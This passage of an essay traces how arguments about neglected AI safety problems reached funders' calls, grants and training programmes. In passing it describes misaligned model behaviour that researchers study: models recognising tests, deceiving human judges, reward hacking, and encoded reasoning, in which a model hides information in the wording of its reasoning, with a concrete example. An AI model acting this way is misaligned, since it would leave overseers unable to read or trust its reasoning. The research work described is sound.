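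Dai's argument is strongest as advice on where the next researcher should work. That person could do more by demonstrating a danger that companies have missed than by joining work on a problem that already delays their products. The argument is a much weaker reason to abandon legible problems altogether, which would be right only if leaders would wait for solutions and use the extra time well.

### Which of Dai's problems have become legible?

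Commenters repeatedly asked for examples. Dai had left them out because readers who could not follow an example might dismiss it as unreal, but he then published a list. *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize* has 25 main entries in four groups:

- **Philosophy:** what makes a decision rational, what moral claims mean and how philosophical reasoning works.
- **Flaws in particular ideas:** difficulties with utilitarianism, with "provable" safety and with designing AI to accept correction, among others.
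- **Human weaknesses:** moral beliefs that grow out of competition for status, the corrupting effect of power, and manipulation by AI.
- **Strategy:** the low value of short pauses in AI development compared with long ones, the difficulty of winning a race while taking precautions, and the likelihood that attack will be easier than defence.

Dai wrote that some of his problems had become more legible over the years, but did not say which. Manipulation is one of the stronger candidates. Press reports of chatbot users who developed delusions gave leaders and the public a concrete example of part of the problem, though Dai also worries about deliberate attacks on people's values. Leike's public criticism of OpenAI's priorities in 2024 made it easier to see how hard it is to race safely. Decision theory still concerns only a tiny field.

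One sceptic asked for an alignment problem that had once seemed like navel-gazing and was now obviously important. A good candidate is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Researchers made this problem clear to others mainly by demonstrating it in working models. This supports the view that some obscure problems become clear as AI improves, but it offers less hope for problems such as what moral claims mean, which experiments on models are unlikely to settle.

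Dai doubted that anyone could explain all 25 entries to the people who need to understand them. He thought it might be more effective to convince decision-makers that there are probably important problems neither they nor their advisers can see. They would then have a reason for caution without following every argument. They would also need a way to decide when they had been cautious enough, since there could always be another unnoticed problem.

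## How the arguments reached funders and researchers

Dai's advice, like the older arguments from neglectedness, tractability and delegation, matters only if somebody acts on it. Sometimes an argument persuades a researcher directly. A funder can also write the argument into a call for proposals and pay for projects or training places, which leads the recipients to publish papers they would not otherwise have written. But a funder may instead choose topics for other reasons and add the argument afterwards, so the call alone doesn't show whether the argument influenced the choice.

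Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has particular influence as a funder. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of funders in the field, estimates that it gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025. The other funders in the digest gave about $150 million in total, some of which may be counted twice. These sums include policy work. Coefficient Giving's technical grants came to more than $150 million that year, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page by MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers.

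### From agendas to calls for proposals

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, issued the first large call for proposals. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in early 2015, and Open Philanthropy saw the resulting competition as an important step for a new field. The institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) includes all three factors of the test. The criteria included a project's likelihood of success multiplied by its importance if it succeeded. The money was for research that would "otherwise go unperformed" because it was long-term, speculative, non-commercial or outside the mainstream. Proposals that suited the institute would generally not suit government agencies or corporate laboratories. The institute also excluded research aimed at making AI more capable, much as Soares and Fallenstein had with their focus filter.

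According to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, 37 researchers received $6.5 million. The institute used something like the three-factor test to decide what was eligible, then funded rival approaches. Some projects fitted the criteria closely. One group planned toy models of an agent that does not resist correction, and another planned software for agents that must decide whether to trust modified versions of themselves. Both subjects were on MIRI's 2014 list, and companies had little reason to pay for either. But the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA also won a grant, after arguing that proofs about self-improving machines rest on unrealistic assumptions and that researchers should test such machines as the machines gain experience.

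One recipient set out to improve the argument itself by modelling how much good extra money would do in different kinds of safety research. The model would allow for diminishing returns and for uncertainty about when advanced AI would arrive and what form it would take. If advanced AI was many years away, it made sense to build up the field first. But people are better at solving near-term problems, and more people would be available later to work on distant ones. The project was to end with advice on what the safety community should fund.

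The plainest appeal to neglectedness is in Christiano's *AI alignment topics*, an undated offer of funding. It mentions logical induction, so he probably wrote it in 2016 or later. He listed 20 topics that seemed interesting to him and "particularly likely to be neglected", but did not say how many people worked on them or why he thought any particular topic was neglected. Several were close to his own research, such as combining fairly capable AI systems into a better one. Someone who has just proposed an idea can easily tell that few others are working on it, but is not a good judge of whether more people should. Christiano warned readers that the list would favour topics he considered important.

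His list also included robustness and the transparency of machine learning models. Both fields became crowded, but he had asked for narrower work, such as guarantees about a system's worst behaviour and ways to predict whether a model would turn on its developers, so parts of what he wanted may have stayed neglected.

The Future of Life Institute's *Examples of Possible RFP Topics for 2018 Grants* (2017), which came two years after the institute's first competition, credits many of its suggestions to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and MIRI's agent foundations agenda. An applicant could choose one of these topics without knowing why Soares and Fallenstein had thought it uncrowded or why Amodei and colleagues had thought it ready for experiments. An argument can therefore affect people who have never read it, even after its premises are out of date.

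### Open Philanthropy's two requests

Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, published in 2021, covered four directions: measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and truthful and honest AI. Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal justified the request by the importance of the problem, describing how training on human feedback could fail, for example if a model deceived the people judging it or pursued the wrong goal in unfamiliar situations. Applicants had to explain how their work would help prevent such failures, but they did not have to say whether anyone else was already doing it. The request was limited to AI built from large neural networks. This was close to Christiano's premise in 2016, and most of MIRI's topics did not fit it well.

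Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) gives the total awarded as $16.6 million. Together with Open Philanthropy's earlier notice of the same title (2022), it names 28 recipients:

| Research direction | Named recipients |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 |
| Improving human feedback | 8 |
| Truthful and honest AI | 8 |
| Measuring and forecasting risks | 2 |
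| Other | 2 |

Neither notice gives the sum for each direction, so these numbers are only a rough guide to where the money went. The even split among the three largest groups looks more like a funder diversifying than one ranking problems by neglectedness. In 2020, Critch had rated preference learning much less neglected than interpretability. Open Philanthropy did want a less common kind of feedback research, on tasks that people find hard to judge, but it did not cite neglectedness as a reason.

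Most recipients were university academics, and some would probably have done similar work with other money. Even when a recipient later publishes something important, the grant may have contributed little. Monte MacDiarmid, who received a grant for interpretability, later led Anthropic's 2025 study of how reward hacking can cause wider misbehaviour. The grant may have helped him stay in alignment research, but he did the later study at a company, on a different problem.

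Open Philanthropy gave more specific reasons in its *Request for Proposals* (2025), which set aside about $40 million for 21 research areas. The staff marked eight as favourites, including tests of AI control and practical uses of interpretability. They set a high bar for three others (more transparent model designs, conceptual work on the risks, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence). Yet they doubted that existing techniques would work on AI far more capable than people, and expected that fundamental research would be necessary. They also said the list was biased towards areas their evaluators knew and was not a ranking by importance. The high bar for new approaches might therefore mean that good proposals are rare or hard to recognise, even if the problem matters most.

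Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the detailed guide to the 21 areas, restricts funding in one area to projects that include encoded reasoning. Encoded reasoning occurs when a model hides information it needs for a task in the wording of its written reasoning. For example, it might store the result of an intermediate calculation by choosing to begin with "Sure" or "Alright". The staff gave all three factors as reasons for the restriction. They thought that most research on whether models' written reasoning is faithful had neglected encoded reasoning, and that it was both riskier and easier to mitigate than other kinds of unfaithfulness.

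Elsewhere in the guide, the staff used related arguments to narrow a research area. They wanted studies of models that competently pursue forbidden goals, and excluded studies of models that merely make mistakes, because they expected developers to fix mistakes while making models more capable. This is a version of the commercial-default argument. The staff also gave lower priority to some methods of finding and removing hidden faults in models because the methods were so difficult. The main request mentions that AI may soon do AI research as a reason for urgency, but does not suggest leaving any problem for AI to solve.

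### The Alignment Project and the shortage of evaluators

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) said in its Alignment Forum post presenting the Alignment Project that it had deliberately chosen areas that the AI safety community "currently underrates". *Our priority research areas*, the version on the project's own website, shares much of the post's wording but omits that remark. An area can also be underrated even when many people work on it. The institute may have chosen its topics with neglect in mind, but it made the point to specialists, who would care about it, and left it out of the guidance for a wider range of applicants.

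In both versions, the institute says it described some areas in more detail because its staff or collaborators had worked on them. The forum version gives scalable oversight, including debate, as an example. Applicants could propose other subjects, but they had more guidance on those closest to the staff's research.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. The institute assessed them for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. Feasibility is close to tractability, but neglectedness was not a criterion. Still, the awards suggest that the project reached beyond the usual researchers. Economists at Yale and MIT received money to apply the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. A Stanford team will test a training method whose results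 should be easier to predict. The team includes Surya Ganguli, who also received one of Open Philanthropy's 2022 grants.

A grant to economists is more likely to bring new effort into alignment than a grant to someone already in the field, though the economists may leave when the money runs out. UK AISI had planned another funding round for summer 2026, but now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme this year is unlikely.

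Funders also need people who can judge proposals. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, admitted that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its funding, though he was also surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for money. The research organisation FAR.AI had $12 million from Open Philanthropy to pass on to others. According to its *Grantmaking* page, it had so few evaluators that it could consider only researchers nominated by experts with strong records. Such a rule disadvantages anyone working on a truly neglected problem, since few experts will know the work well enough to nominate them.

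Coefficient Giving's staff write in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they have since closed a call for proposals to spend more time looking for people to fill important gaps that had attracted no good applications. This approach comes closer to acting on neglectedness than the earlier calls did, because the funder starts from the missing work. It also takes far more staff time per dollar, and the organisation expects to give about $1 billion to AI work in 2026.

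### AE Studio's "neglected approaches"

The software consultancy AE Studio went further than any of these funders by choosing what to work on mainly by how neglected it was. The company, which then had about 150 staff, had used its profits to develop brain-computer interfaces. It added alignment research because it had come to expect advanced AI sooner. In an agenda from around the end of 2023, it argued that researchers have explored little of the vast range of possible approaches. The leading approaches, it said, might be "local maxima", better than anything similar but worse than something nobody has tried. In that case, trying many neglected ideas would be better than adding people to the popular ones.

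Suppose there are ten neglected ideas, each with a 3% chance of success. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be as low as 3%. Three of AE Studio's ten ideas relied on better brain-computer interfaces, which would be used to make human researchers more capable, to map people's values, and to train AI on signals from the brain. All three fail if that technology arrives too late.

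AE Studio chose neglected ideas that had a reasonable chance of helping and that the company could contribute to. Its leading proposal was to work out how empathy and other social behaviour arise in the brain and to build something similar into AI. It guessed that researchers had overlooked this partly because most of them came from mathematics and computer science and knew little cognitive science. 80,000 Hours says neglect counts in a problem's favour only if there is a plausible bad reason for it, and this explanation offers one.

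Other items on the list were less clearly neglected. One was combining neuroscience with mechanistic interpretability, a field that became crowded during 2024. Another was AI with provable safety properties, which the British government was funding on a large scale by that autumn.

The most serious objection is that the rule leaves out harm. Suppose an idea has a 3% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 1% chance of doing 400 units of harm. Its expected value is 3 − 4 = −1, however few people work on it. Neglect increases the risk, because the first person to join a small field has a large effect, good or bad. An AI trained on brain signals might learn to produce the signals instead of helping the person, and detailed knowledge of how people form values could help an AI manipulate them. AE Studio acknowledged that many of its proposals could do harm as well as good, and said that an agenda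 without a convincing plan for avoiding such dangers was not viable. This in effect adds a fourth test, which a project should pass before anyone considers how neglected it is.

There are few results to judge the programme by. The shallow review of 2025 listed three outputs for it, but AE Studio was betting mainly on finding one unusual idea that works. Such a strategy can look like a failure for years and still be right, so it is hard for the company or anyone else to tell when to stop.

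### Mentors and newcomers

Training programmes affect a newcomer's choice of problem more directly than an essay can. In MATS, which originally stood for ML Alignment and Theory Scholars, fellows work with a mentor or organisation on that mentor's kind of problem. Open Philanthropy's *Adam Jermyn Independent AI Alignment Research* also lists two grants to MATS, totalling $3,382,029.

This arrangement tends to preserve the field's current mix of topics. By McAleese's count, about 15 times as many people work on interpretability as on agent foundations. If the same share of each group became mentors and every mentor took the same number of fellows, interpretability would also gain about 15 times as many newcomers. Other things being equal, though, each newcomer would add more in the smaller field. A programme can correct for this by recruiting mentors from small fields, but only if they exist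 and have time. Popular topics also have advantages for beginners, such as experienced supervisors and a better chance of a job afterwards.

Newcomers may also help decide what later researchers can get money for. According to MATS's page on Coefficient Giving's stream, a fellow might write a section of a future call for proposals, which would involve following a mentor's guidance, reviewing the literature and asking many outside experts for their views. One of the mentors, Jake Mendel, is a grantmaker and former Apollo Research researcher whose listed subjects include interpretability. Asking many experts should catch the mistakes of any one of them, but a problem that almost nobody studies will have little literature and few experts to argue for it.

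### Other explanations

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023), a history of work on catastrophic risks from AI, attributes much of the field's growth to outside events. Deep learning and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* drew in researchers and money after 2014. Deep learning also gave people a clearer idea of what advanced AI might look like, which led to more experiments. On this account, researchers would have turned from theory to experiments even if nobody had argued that present-day systems were more tractable. Christiano's argument relied on the same advances in deep learning, so we can't tell from the timing of the change how much was due to his argument and how much to the advances themselves.

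At least five other causes could produce the same pattern:

- **Company hiring:** people move to the topics for which companies offer jobs.
- **Access to models:** researchers study what they can afford to run. Open Philanthropy offered in 2021 to pay for OpenAI's language models, and UK AISI offers computing power along with its grants.
- **Ease of publication:** researchers prefer projects with predictable results. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute wanted applicants to say what they would publish or build each year.
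- **Imitation:** a successful paper supplies methods and questions for others to copy. Open Philanthropy defined many of its 2025 areas by pointing to earlier papers.
- **Personal taste:** some problems are more enjoyable than others, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team admitted about its own work.

Several other reasons for choosing a research topic overlap with tractability. A topic with available models and clear experiments is easier to make progress on, so a researcher who chooses it for convenience may pick the same topic as one who weighs importance, neglectedness and tractability. The influence of neglectedness is easier to separate from other motives, because someone who follows it should become less willing to join a field as it fills up, while imitation and hiring draw more people into a growing field. Mechanistic interpretability kept attracting people as it grew, which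 suggests that neglectedness was not what drew most of the later arrivals, although some may have been relying on old impressions of the field's size.

Better evidence would be fairly easy to collect. UK AISI could follow all 101 applicants on its shortlist and compare those who narrowly won grants with those who narrowly lost. If the losers turn to other subjects, the grants redirected research effort, but if they do the same research with other money, the grants mostly funded work that would have happened anyway. A training programme could test whether the neglectedness argument itself has an effect by showing a random half of its applicants how many people work on each topic before they rank their mentors.

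Open Philanthropy's rule on encoded reasoning offers another test. Researchers study encoded reasoning and other kinds of unfaithful reasoning with similar models and methods, and publish in the same places. If work on encoded reasoning grew much faster than work on the other kinds after the 2025 call, access and ease of publication would not explain the difference well. Company interest could still contribute to it, because developers want to read their models' reasoning for their own purposes.

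The best evidence that an argument influenced a single grant is a decision that the funder's other reasons would not have supported. Open Philanthropy, for example, cited neglectedness when it made its first grant to MIRI, after its reviewers had given the research low marks. The delegation argument plausibly led to a whole line of research on training strong models with weak supervisors. OpenAI's Superalignment team designed its 2023 experiment around the main difficulty in its own plan to delegate research. Companies had little immediate need for the answer, since people could still judge most of what their products did. OpenAI's computing power and a clear numerical score help explain why the experiment was possible and why others took it up, but not why anyone asked the question. FAR.AI later gave a grant to Nicholas Tomlin at Berkeley, who wanted to use the same idea to explain the decisions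 of superhuman chess and Go programs.

RLHF and related training grew after ChatGPT because companies kept hiring for this work, which made their products better. Neglectedness did not cause this growth, since anyone following that argument would have turned to other research areas by then.
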